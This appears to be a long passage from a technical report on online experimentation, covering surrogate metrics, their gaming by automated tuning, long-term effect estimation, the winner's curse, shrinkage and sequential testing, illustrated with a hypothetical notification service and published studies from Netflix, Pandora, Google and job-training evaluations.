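A harmful side effect can cause the paradox, but it can also occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a change that greatly increases engagement among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduces it among those likely to leave. Suppose 80% of the notification service's users are loyal and 20% are wavering.

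| | Loyal users | Wavering users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weekly visits | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Value of one more visit | 0.2 points | 10 points | |
| Change in retention | +0.12 points | −4 points | −0.7 points |

More visits help both groups, and the average number of visits rises, but retention falls because the lost visits mattered much more.

Bibaut and colleagues also explain how hidden confounding can violate surrogacy. Suppose people with more free time watch more on a streaming service this week and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. A prediction fitted to past users will then overstate the effect of viewing on retention, because some of that effect is due to free time. In an experiment, a person who reached ten hours of viewing only because of the treatment probably has less free time than someone who would have reached ten hours without it, and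 so is less likely to keep subscribing, even though their early measurements are identical. Recording free time would solve this, but services can rarely do so. Some of the media platforms in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop doubted that anyone could fully remove the confounding between short-term and long-term engagement.

### How tuning breaks a surrogate

A participant in that workshop gave an example of gaming. Past experiments might show that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days, because both reflect how much people like the service. A team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every 7 days. People would open the app when the notification arrived, even if they liked the service no more than before.

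The 0.05 in the notification service's index is open to the same kind of gaming, because it describes visits that the old rules produced.

Suppose the engineers score 100 candidate rules with the index. For 95 of them, additional visits are worth the usual 5 points each, and the best of these rules adds 0.1 visits. The other five hide names and add 0.4 visits each. The index is exactly right for the 95 rules and 3.1 points too high for each of the five, so its average error is only 0.16 points. An engineer who checked it on a random sample of rules would probably be satisfied. But the loop picks the rule with the highest predicted gain, so it chooses one that hides names, with a predicted gain of 2 points, over the best of the other 95, with a predicted gain of 0.5.

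A surrogate that worked well before tuning may stop working afterward. By Prentice's definition, a surrogate's validity depends on the treatments being compared, and an automated search keeps generating new ones.

Refitting the index on newer data may not help either. If hidden names add 0.4 visits for every user, the slope stays the same, as it did in the correlation test. In the new records, retention will be 0.169 plus 0.05 per visit, so the refitted index will predict just as large a gain from the next rule of this kind. The engineers would also have had to wait 180 days for the new records.

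### Learning from past experiments

The owners can better estimate how much additional visits improve retention by using past experiments that ran long enough to measure it. Each experiment assigned rules at random, so free time can't explain the resulting difference in retention, except by chance. If a set of rules added 0.4 visits on average and raised retention by 0.4 points, each prompted visit raised retention by about 1 point, provided the rules affected retention only through visits.

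Chance matters a lot, however, when experiments have small effects. If a treatment group happens to include more people with free time, both its visits and its retention will be too high. A regression of the estimated effects on retention against the estimated effects on visits will then give a slope of about

(β*V* + *bN*)/(*V* + *N*),

where β is the true value of a visit that a rule causes, *b* is the slope among ordinary users, *V* is the variance of the true effects on visits, and *N* is the variance of their chance errors. With β = 0.01, *b* = 0.05 and equal variances, the slope is 0.03, three times too high. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this bias. Sigerson and colleagues suggest a way to see it: reshuffle who got which version, so that no experiment has any real effect, and strong relationships between metrics will still appear.

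Bibaut and colleagues remove the bias by splitting the users of each experiment at random. In the simplest version, with two halves, the estimate is

β̂ = Σ*v*₁*y*₂/Σ*v*₁*v*₂,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the effects on visits in the first and second halves, *y*₂ is the effect on retention in the second half, and the sums run over all the experiments. The two halves contain different people, so a lucky draw in one has no connection with luck in the other. Their method can also allow for effects that bypass visits, if other early measurements reflect them. Muting could play this role for annoyance.

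The usual obstacle is a shortage of long experiments. Learning an index this way requires at least as many of them as the index has components, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many organisations have too few. Teams also tend to stop experiments early when the results look terrible, so the long ones provide little evidence about harmful changes. The participants mostly agreed that an index works well only among experiments of the same kind, and that one learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a change to ranking.

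### Matching to similar experiments

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, propose a method for companies with a large store, or reservoir, of completed long experiments. Their Experiment Reservoir Surrogate doesn't predict what individual users will do. It uses the effect that each experiment had on each day:

1. Take the new experiment's daily effects over its first few weeks.
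2. Find the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar path.
3. Among those experiments, fit a regression that predicts the late effect from the early ones.
4. Apply it to the new experiment.

Hartog and colleagues tried this on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, using the effects on days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. They scaled each path before matching so that only its shape mattered. Suppose a new rule in the notification service raises the share of daily active users by 2.0 points in its first week, 1.5 in its second and 1.1 in its third. The method would match it with an earlier rule whose effect faded from 1.0 to 0.75 to 0.55, rather than with one whose effect held steady at 2.0. If earlier rules whose effects faded this way eventually lost users, the method can predict a loss for the new one.

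The DoorDash data supported working with treatment effects and matching similar experiments. Treatment effects changed over time differently from the metrics themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the standard assumptions. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 tests, the 50 closest experiments followed a detectably different relationship from the rest. The method predicted late effects more accurately than two simpler methods that start from each group's average outcomes.

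The method doesn't need a surrogacy assumption or require every past experiment to be comparable with the new one. It assumes that past and new experiments come from the same population, but a rule that a search picked out of thousands for its early effects is not a typical member of that population. If hidden names produced the same steady gain as wanted replies for three weeks, and the annoyance only built up later, the method would match the rule with successful ones. It also requires past experiments that ran long enough to measure the outcome, which takes 180 days for this service.

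### Treatments that continue

Unlike a drug given as a single course, a new notification rule keeps sending alerts after the experiment ends, so measurements from the first weeks can't capture its whole effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) accounts for this by using the treatment people receive in each later period as a predictor.

Another approach is to estimate how people move between states and project those movements forward. Hartog and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), which uses a Markov model. In such a model, the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and the treatment, and not on anything that happened earlier. Suppose the notification service tests a rule on a group of users, half of whom were active in the week before. If *q* is the share of active users, *a* the weekly chance that an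 active user becomes inactive and *r* the weekly chance that an inactive user returns, next week's share is

*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*r*.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who become inactive each week | 5% | 8% |
| Inactive users who return each week | 10% | 14% |
| Active after 1 week | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Active after 6 weeks | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| Active after 26 weeks | 66.4% | 63.6% |

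The new rule stays ahead for six weeks because it brings back inactive users, who are plentiful at the start. It then falls behind because it also drives active users away faster. An owner who looked only at the share of active users would see a gain throughout a six-week test, but the weekly rates in the same data predict the later loss.

The projection assumes that the rates stay constant for six months and that the two states capture everything relevant about a user. Hidden names would probably violate both assumptions. Someone who has opened one disappointing alert may still be curious about the next, while someone who has opened twenty may be about to delete the app, but the model applies the same rates to both as long as they are active. The engineers could add a state for users who have recently opened several useless alerts, but they would have to think of it, and the test would have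 to run long enough for people to reach that state.

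## How well early signals have predicted late outcomes

A company can check its early predictions by letting some experiments run longer and comparing each prediction with the late result. Few companies have published such comparisons. Some of the published comparisons count how often the prediction and the late result would lead to the same decision. Others measure how far apart the two are, which is a harder test.

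### The same decision after two weeks

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared two-week predictions with two-month results at Netflix. The tests covered 1,098 new versions of the algorithms that personalise the service. The late outcome was the average of a daily measurement over 63 days. The early signal was a surrogate index that predicted this average from the first 14 days of the same measurement.

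| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 95% agreement | How often the index and the 63-day result gave the same statistical conclusion |
| 79% precision | Among versions that the index rated significantly positive, the share that were also significantly positive at 63 days |
| 65% recall | Among versions that were significantly positive at 63 days, the share that the index had picked out |

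The paper's introduction describes precision and recall as comparisons with what "actually shipped", but its results use a hypothetical rule of launching every version with a significantly positive 63-day result.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a method that always answered "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results. The figure also seems slightly too high. About 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, compared with 79% of the 63-day results, so the two could have agreed in at most about 92.5% of cases.

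Precision and recall are more informative. The index missed about a third of the versions that would have launched based on the longer test, but none of the versions it favored turned out significantly negative. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile because Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed gains, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. They assume that the additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones and that their gains can be added together.

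The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so the two are more likely to agree. Suppose a notification rule raises the share of daily active users by 0.4 percentage points for 14 days and then lowers it by 0.1 points for the next 49. The 63-day average is still positive, at 0.01 points, although the rule has been lowering daily use since the third week. Owners who care about day 180 would do better to look only at the last few weeks.

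### Effects that grow for a year

Some effects take much longer than 63 days to develop. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. For 21 months from June 2014, Pandora kept each listener in one group and varied the number of ads between groups. Nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A larger control group kept the usual schedule of four breaks an hour with an average of 1.5 ads each.

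The heaviest schedule allowed four times as many ads as the lightest, but its listeners heard only 84% more, because advertisers didn't fill every slot and the experiment changed the ads only in Pandora's mobile apps.

A 1% increase in ads per hour reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start of the experiment and by 0.07% at the end. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. Sigerson and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that effects after a year can be more than double those at two months. A one-month test would have shown the right direction but underestimated the size of the effect by a factor of about three.

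Whether that error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a similar service is considering 10% more ads per hour. A one-month test would predict a 0.2% loss of listening, and the eventual loss would be 0.7%. If the owners want to play as many ads as possible, either figure supports the change, because the total number of ads played rises by 9.8% using the early figure and 9.2% using the late one. If they are willing to lose at most 0.5% of listening, the early figure would lead them to accept a change that eventually exceeds their limit.

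Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether. Only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days people used Pandora, so a test that tracked time per visit would have missed most of the loss. The time needed for results to stabilise also varies with the outcome. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening took over a year to stabilise, but paid subscriptions took less than six months.

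Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate these effects without using the random assignment, as a company with no experiment would have to. They followed the same listeners over time, added detailed controls, and used differences in advertisers' demand between cities and age groups. The resulting estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They implied that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads led more people to pay for the ad-free version. A surrogate index fitted to historical records can have the same kind of error.

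### Separating learning from everything else

An effect may grow because people gradually change their habits, or because the season or another part of the product changed. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separated these causes when studying *ads blindness*, in which people who have seen poor ads become less inclined to click on later ones. Statistical adjustment didn't work because the change in people's habits had a small effect on the results, and many other things could have a larger one.

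One solution was to add a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same version after several months on different ones. Any difference in their behavior must then come from what they experienced earlier. But this result arrives only after the treatment has ended.

To follow learning as it happened, Google drew a new random sample each day from people who normally got the old version, and gave them the new version for that day only. It compared them with people who had had the new version throughout. Both groups saw the new version on the same day, but only the second group had had time to learn from it.

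The notification service could do this with alerts that hide the sender's name. Suppose people who normally see names open 20% of these alerts on the one day they receive them, while people who have received them for two months open 12%. The difference of 8 percentage points measures how far the second group has learned to ignore them. It would understate the reaction if the most annoyed people had already deleted the app. Google's results could be biased in a similar way, because it identified people by browser cookies, and people whose cookies last for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since the quality of the ads predicted how people's behavior changed.

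In ten of Google's experiments, people's willingness to click approached a new level along roughly exponential curves, fast at first and then more slowly, at about the same rate. If a company knows the half-life *h*, the time by which half the eventual effect has appeared, it can estimate the share that has appeared by day *t* as

1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe estimated that ranking changes on social media platforms take about a month to produce half of their eventual effect on daily active users. If those effects also follow an exponential curve, a 7-day test shows about 15% of the eventual effect, a 14-day test 28% and a 60-day test 75%. The owners could multiply a 7-day estimate by 6.7 to project the final effect, but this would also multiply its margin of error by 6.7.

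Google also built models to predict the eventual learning from short-term measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a fuller account of the same work, reports that learning depended on the relevance of the earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. The models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changing the design of the page where the ads appeared were much harder to predict. Each data point was a study of about three months, so there were few. Several studies tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, because when engineers leave out one study to test the model, a very similar one may remain in the training data.

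Google acted on the findings by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

### When the sign changes

In the Pandora experiment, a short test would at least have shown the correct direction of the effect. The workshop's participants thought this was typical, and public evidence mostly supports them. For example, Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other.

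The participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more common:

- **Content quality.** YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms reversed in a similar way.
- **Heavy monetisation.** A game that pushes players to spend more can raise revenue at first and lose it later as players leave.
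- **Pricing.** On a travel site, the time between booking and stay can distort early results.

Reversals are rare among ordinary experiments, but this is only partly reassuring for an automated loop, because a search for quick gains in visits is likely to find clickbait, which is one of the exceptions.

The participants also agreed that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than the simplest one, the short-run effect on the outcome itself. They mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run effect, so the two effects may still differ in size. For the notification service, the simplest surrogate would be the share of people who are satisfied users after a week. The finding doesn't support using visits as a surrogate, because visits measure something else.

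Some outcomes have no useful short-run version. A one-week test can't measure how many people are active in a month, and most people book travel too rarely for two weeks of bookings to be informative. Early revenue can mislead if the service earned it in ways that reduced engagement. The participants were more open to elaborate indices in these cases, but they were wary of indices that nobody could explain, because the people deciding on a launch usually want to know why an index moved.

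### Whether past experiments improve the prediction

Hartog and colleagues tested their reservoir method, which matches a new experiment to similar past ones, on the 196 DoorDash experiments in date order. They built reservoirs from the first 50 to 140 experiments and predicted the day-55 effects in the next 50. This is close to how a company would use the method, because no prediction draws on experiments that came later.

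They compared it with two methods that predict the late average for each group and subtract one from the other. *Aggregate Surrogate* uses one formula for both groups. Suppose orders per customer normally rise by 10% between the early and late periods, while the effects of new features usually fade by half. If the treatment group averages 2.2 orders early on and the control group 2.0, the method predicts 2.42 and 2.20, an effect of 0.22. Based on past effects, the early difference of 0.2 would be expected to shrink to 0.10. *Armwise Surrogate* avoids this bias by fitting a separate formula to each group. But group averages fluctuate much more than treatment effects do, so errors in the two predictions can be much larger than the difference between them.

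The reservoir method's lower typical error supports predicting late effects from early ones, but the test left out two important comparisons. Hartog and colleagues had only group averages, so they couldn't test a surrogate index built from individual users' data. They also didn't test the early effect on its own, which the workshop's participants found hard to beat as a surrogate. And the lower error doesn't show how many launch decisions the method would have improved.

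### Early results that predicted almost nothing

The most discouraging evidence comes from job training. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used the randomised evaluation of the JTPA programme, whose centres had to meet targets for trainees' jobs and pay. The evaluation randomly assigned accepted applicants at 16 centres either to be allowed into the programme or to be kept out for 18 months. Surveys recorded their employment and earnings over the first 18 months and, for a smaller sample, over 30 months.

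Nobody can observe how much one person gained, so the researchers divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, race, recent employment and training centre. For each group, they calculated the programme's effect, along with the trainees' average result on four performance measures: employment and hourly pay on leaving the programme, and employment and weekly earnings three months later.

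No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in the programme's effects. For women, 15 of the 16 estimated relationships were negative. Where trainees' average pay on leaving was $1 an hour higher, the programme's effect on 18-month earnings was about $578 lower. The employment measures predicted effects somewhat better for men, with three positive relationships significant at the 10% level. Waiting three months before measuring usually made the predictions worse.

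These results are stronger evidence that the measures were uninformative than that they pointed the wrong way. Only one of the 32 relationships for men and women was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two on average. The estimated effects for each group were also imprecise, which would make even a good measure look like a poor predictor.

Heckman and colleagues review six other studies of the same question in employment programs. Four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favorable study covered a single course that trained welfare recipients as home health aides.

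### Why Netflix and job training disagree

The job-training measures describe how trainees did without comparing them with anyone else, while Netflix's early signal is the difference between two randomly assigned groups. The invented figures below show how much a comparison group matters.

| Trainees | Employed after training | Would have been employed anyway | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
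| Recently employed | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Long out of work | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

A job-training centre can raise its employment rate by admitting people who recently had jobs, but it would then be favouring people it helps far less than the long-term unemployed. A platform can make the same mistake if it chooses notifications by predicted clicks, as Instagram's older model did.

The study therefore shows that early *levels* predicted late effects badly, but not whether early *effects* would have predicted them better. The estimates for women give some reason to doubt that they would, because those estimates changed a lot over time. Among women who had last worked three to five months before they applied, the programme raised earnings by $171 over 18 months but lowered them by $7,677 over 30 months. But the longer follow-up had only 1,147 women, compared with 4,886 in the shorter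 one, so much of the change may be noise.

Netflix also had an easier problem because it tested one kind of change and predicted nine weeks ahead, with the first two weeks already included in the outcome. JTPA offered classroom courses, on-the-job training and help with job searches to people in very different circumstances, and the researchers looked as far as 30 months ahead. The better results for the home health aides, who were fairly similar people taking the same course, fit this explanation.

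Heckman and colleagues' method tests only whether the measures rewarded centres for admitting the people who would benefit most. If the targets made staff work harder and this raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the comparison between groups wouldn't show the increase.

### Luck that early and late results share

At Netflix, the early and late results came from the same people. If chance puts more keen viewers in the treatment group, both results will be too high. Statisticians call this *correlated measurement error*, and it makes early signals look better at predicting late outcomes than they are.

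If the random errors at 14 and 63 days have a correlation of 0.8, a new version with no effect that looks significantly positive at 14 days has about a 44% chance of looking significantly positive at 63 days too. That chance would be only 2.5% if the 63-day result came from different people. Correlated errors probably explain some of the agreement in the Netflix tests, but they can't explain all of it, because far more of the 63-day results were significant than chance would produce.

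The same error biased the regression of late effects on early ones across the notification service's past experiments. The estimated gain in retention per additional visit was 3 percentage points instead of 1. Analysts can measure the error with placebo experiments, in which they reshuffle the records of who got which version. Any relationship between visits and retention in these experiments comes from chance differences between the groups that affect both measures.

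If the real experiments show the same slope as the placebo ones, they provide no evidence that raising visits raises retention. If the slopes differ, analysts can subtract the part due to luck:

| | Variance of effects on visits | Covariance with effects on retention | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real experiments | 0.020 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |
| Placebo experiments | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

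The slope in each row is the covariance divided by the variance, and the slope in the last row matches the true value of 0.01. Larger experiments also help, but slowly. With four times as many users in each, the uncorrected slope would fall from 0.03 to 0.018.

Experiment splitting, which takes the early and late effects from different people, leaves half of the late data unused when the data is split in two. Bibaut and colleagues describe a version with more parts. With five, analysts pair the effect on retention in each part with the effect on visits in the other four, then combine all five pairings. The company needs to store only the averages for each part. The method still requires experiments that had a real effect on visits. If the true effects are tiny, the calculation divides by a number close to zero and the result becomes unstable.

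A company could check its launch decisions in the same way, by making the early decision with half the users and judging it by the late result in the other half. Each half would have a margin of error about 40% larger than the whole experiment's, so noise would cause more of the disagreements between the early decision and the late result.

### Few long experiments, and unusual ones

The largest platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues found only seven platforms that run some tests of single features for three months or longer, though there may be others.

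Long-running experiments are a selected group. Teams usually end an experiment once it shows a very large effect in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Experts may also extend a test because of something the early metrics don't show. If all of the notification service's long experiments changed weekly visits by less than 0.1, the company can learn little from them about a rule that adds 0.4. Because few harmful changes are tested for long, a company has to assume that its surrogate detects harm as well as it detects benefit.

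Short experiments also measure mostly active users, because someone who doesn't use a product during the test week may never enter the experiment.

A few long experiments can help check an index, but a small number of successes is weak evidence that it is reliable. If an index predicts the direction correctly in 20 long experiments out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes the 20 experiments are typical of the changes the company will make next. The notification service could make that assumption more likely to hold by choosing some of its new rules at random and testing each for the full 180 days, regardless of the first week's results.

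## Attributing an improvement to a particular change

By the time a 180-day result arrives, the notification service's owners may have released several newer rules, and they have to work out which rule to credit. Attributing an improvement to a change means claiming that the improvement would not have happened without the change. This is a claim about a treatment effect, and a chart of the outcome before and after the release can't establish it.

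### Before and after

Suppose visits per user were 2.7 in the week before a new rule and 3.2 in the week after. The engineers wrote the rule because 2.7 was well below the usual 3.0. If the low week was bad luck, visits would have returned to about 3.0 under the old rule too. School holidays added another 0.1, and a faster version of the app, which another team released the same day, added 0.05. That leaves 0.05 for the rule, a tenth of the rise.

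Comparing the figure with the same week last year would account for the holidays, but not for the app or the recovery. The recovery is regression to the mean, and automated loops are especially prone to it. If a loop replaces its rule whenever visits fall below 2.8, visits will rise after most replacements, even if all the rules are equally good.

Campbell's *Reforms as experiments* examines a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The governor began it after the state had 324 traffic deaths in 1955, an unusually high number. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he credited the crackdown with the 12% drop. Campbell pointed out that the state had acted because 1955 was so bad, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

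### Crediting the right version

Every notification record should include the version of the rule that made the decision, the version of the prediction model the rule used, the time of the decision, and the user's randomly assigned group. Recording only the rule version isn't enough if engineers retrain the model every week.

Suppose the service changes the timing of its alerts on day 0 (change A), their wording on day 60 (change B) and their number on day 120 (change C). Each release keeps the earlier changes. The service surveys new users 180 days after they join.

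| Joined on | Newest change that day | Survey arrives | Time with each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A | Day 180 | 60 days of A, 60 of A+B, 60 of A+B+C |
| Day 60 | B | Day 240 | 60 days of A+B, 120 of A+B+C |
| Day 120 | C | Day 300 | 180 days of A+B+C |

The people who answer on day 185 joined on day 5, before B or C existed. If satisfaction jumps that day, a dashboard that labels results with the current version will still show the jump under C. Nobody who started on C will answer before day 300.

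Stamps prevent that mistake, but they can't show how much each of three changes contributed when the same person experienced all three. To measure each contribution, the service can withhold each new change from a random 10% of users for 180 days, with a separate draw at each release. People who miss B are then as likely as everyone else to have A and C, so comparing users with and without B isolates B's average effect.

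The groups also need to be the same age, counted from the day each person could first have received the change. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014), which describes the PlanOut tool, warns about adding users to a running experiment and assigning them to a new condition. Suppose engineers add a second wording on day 90 and give it only to newly added users. On day 100 those users have seen it for 10 days, while others have seen the first wording for 40 days and may be tired of it. Comparing the first 10 days of each would equalise their ages, but seasonal differences could still affect the result. It is safer to start a new experiment on day 90 and assign new users to each wording. PlanOut's users analyse such experiments separately by default.

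Overlapping changes can also alter one another's effects. Suppose changes A and B each raise the share of satisfied users by 2 points alone, but raise it by only 3 points together. If half the users have A during the test of B, the test will show an effect of 1.5 points, but launching B would add 1 point if the service keeps A and 2 if it drops A. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a method from LinkedIn that uses partly overlapping tests to estimate the effect of one change given the others, or of any combination of changes.

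### The winner's curse

A properly randomised test can still mislead owners who pick out its result because it looks good. They can correct for this with the same formula that discounted top-scoring rules under the regressional mechanism. If true effects and measurement errors both follow normal distributions, the expected true effect is

μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (*x* − μ),

where *x* is the measured effect, σ is its standard error, and μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects of similar changes. Pulling an estimate toward the average in this way is called shrinkage.

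Suppose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the measurement error is 1%. The multiplier is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, so a measured gain of 2% implies an expected true gain of 0.4%. The measured gain would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but there is still about a 19% chance that the change does harm. With four times as many users, the error would be 0.5%, and the same measured gain would imply an expected true gain of 1%.

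The owners can estimate τ from past experiments. If measured effects have a variance of 1.25 and errors account for 1.00 of it, the remaining 0.25 is the variance of the true effects.

Shrinkage can also change which rule looks best. A rule with a measured gain of 1% and an error of 0.25% has a multiplier of 0.8 and an expected true gain of 0.8%, twice that of the rule that measured 2%. A loop that keeps whichever rule has the largest measured gain will favor rules from small, noisy tests.

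In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) checked for the winner's curse by randomly splitting the users in each of 1,026 experiments into two halves. In 168 experiments, the first half gave an at least weakly significant result. The second half, which played no part in the selection, typically showed a smaller effect. The drop was larger in smaller experiments, and very large effects hardly dropped at all. This suggests that most changes do almost nothing and a few do a lot, a pattern that doesn't fit a bell curve. Applying a multiplier of 0.2 to every change would then shrink the few large effects too much.

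*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The original estimates differed from the repeated results by 0.128 percentage points on average. Shrinking them all with the same formula reduced the error to 0.112, and shrinking large effects less reduced it to 0.101. Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the repeats.

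Their more lenient method replaces τ² in the multiplier with (*x*² + τ²)/4. With the figures above, it turns a measured 10% into 9.6%, whereas the standard formula gives 2%. It turns a measured 2% into about 1.0% instead of 0.4%, which is too generous if the true effects do follow a bell curve.

Both versions assume that the new change resembles the past ones. If engineers wrote the past rules and an automated search produced the new ones, τ may be wrong. Shrinkage also doesn't correct for every kind of selection. Mudd and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a single change several times and counts only the tests that passed. The company should include the failed tests too.

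The best correction depends on what the owners want to know. Suppose a version with a true effect of 0.4% wins with a measured effect of 1.0%, beating a version with a true effect of 0.6%. The measured effect is 0.6 points above the winner's true effect and 0.4 points above the best version's true effect, and choosing the wrong version loses 0.2 points. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the first difference always equals the sum of the other two. In its simulations, uncorrected averages were the best guide to which version to launch. Corrections predicted the winner's effect better when the versions were similar, but they can add so much uncertainty that the owners can't tell whether the winner beats the current version.

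### Adding up the launches

Companies often judge a year's work by adding up their winners' measured gains, which adds up the exaggeration too. If a company tests 100 changes with the same true effects and errors as before, and launches any that measures above 2%, it will launch about four on average. Their measured gains will total 9.0% and their true gains 1.8%.

Minyong Lee and Milan Shen published a correction for such totals in 2018, based on work at Airbnb. It estimates the overstatement as

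Σ σᵢ φ((*k*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)/σᵢ),

where *k*ᵢ is the launch threshold for change *i* and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The sum includes changes that failed, because with better luck they might have passed. The exact formula would use the true effects, which nobody knows, so Lee and Shen substitute the measured ones. As Deng and colleagues note, the result corrects the total but not any individual estimate.

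In the example, the correction subtracts 10.9 points on average, leaving −1.9%. This is closer to the true total of 1.8% than the raw 9.0% is, but it is too low because measured effects are more spread out than true ones, which makes too many changes look close to the threshold. The correction works better when experiments are less noisy. If true effects had a standard deviation of 1%, the raw total would be 20.8%, the corrected total 8.9% and the true total 10.4%.

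In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied shrinkage to Amazon's 2023 experiments, assuming that they all followed the same launch criteria. The estimated total impact fell to 41% of the raw sum. Two product groups had the same raw total, but after shrinkage one had almost twice the estimated impact of the other, so budgets based on raw totals would have treated them alike. These estimates come from a model, and Kessler had no holdout group to check them against.

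A cumulative holdout measures the total effect directly. Etsy, an online marketplace, runs one for each quarter's changes and monitors the gap between the holdout's result and the sum of the individual effects. Few companies seem to publish the size of this gap, so the best evidence that adding up individual effects overstates the total comes from split and repeated experiments. In the example, a holdout with a standard error of 1% could easily distinguish a total of 1.8% from one of 9.0%, but not from zero.

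Besides the winner's curse, a gap can come from novelty wearing off or from changes interfering with one another. Eppo, which sells experimentation software, says interactions are rarely responsible for a large gap. In *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, from another vendor, Goetz-Weiss and Cai agree that interactions are rare but note that a holdout captures them and a corrected sum can't.

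Interference between people can distort both methods. Holtz and Aral (2020) cite an analysis of an email campaign at eBay, where the usual comparison overstated the effect by a factor of about two. If the emails lead recipients to win auctions that the control group would otherwise have won, the control group's purchases fall and the campaign looks more effective than it is.

### Looking at the results every day

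A 95% confidence interval has its stated error rate only if engineers check it once, at a time chosen in advance. If a rule has no effect and an engineer checks the results at 20 evenly spaced times, stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero, the chance of a false finding is about 25% instead of 5%. With five checks, it is 14%.

If the engineers plan exactly five checks, they can restore the 5% rate by requiring a result of about 2.4 standard errors each time, instead of 1.96. *Always-valid* methods go further and allow any number of checks at any time. A common version calculates how much better the data fit a range of possible effects than no effect at all:

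√[*s*²/(*s*² + τ²)] × exp[τ²*x*²/(2*s*²(*s*² + τ²))],

where *x* is the current estimate, *s* is its standard error, and τ is a typical effect size that the engineers choose beforehand. If the rule has no effect, this ratio averages 1 at every check, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can therefore look as often as they like and stop when it reaches 20. A badly chosen τ makes the test slower but doesn't raise the rate of false findings.

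| Standard error so far | Gain needed with one planned look | Gain needed with unlimited looks (τ = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.98% | 1.83% |
| 0.25% | 0.49% | 0.77% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.31% |

The higher threshold is a reasonable tradeoff for a service that can't stop its staff from checking a dashboard, but it doesn't remove the winner's curse. Deng and colleagues count stopping on a favorable result as a form of selection, and the estimate at that moment will still be too high on average.

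Stopping early also ends the comparison that the owners need for the 180-day result, so they would do better to stop early only if the early results show harm, and to keep a holdout group if those results are good.

### Testing the decision rule

A company can also evaluate its *decision rule*, which is how it turns an experiment's results into a launch decision. One such rule is "launch the version with the largest significant gain in visits". *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared decision rules at Netflix by estimating how much each would have improved the company's main long-term metric if Netflix had applied it to 123 past experiments.

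Simply adding up the measured gains of the versions each rule would have launched brings back the winner's curse. Using more experiments doesn't help, because each one contributes its own lucky winners. Chou and colleagues use cross-validation instead:

1. Randomly divide the users in each experiment into, say, ten parts.
2. Apply the decision rule to nine parts to pick a version.
3. Measure that version's result on the long-term metric in the tenth part.
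4. Repeat with each part left out in turn, and average the results.

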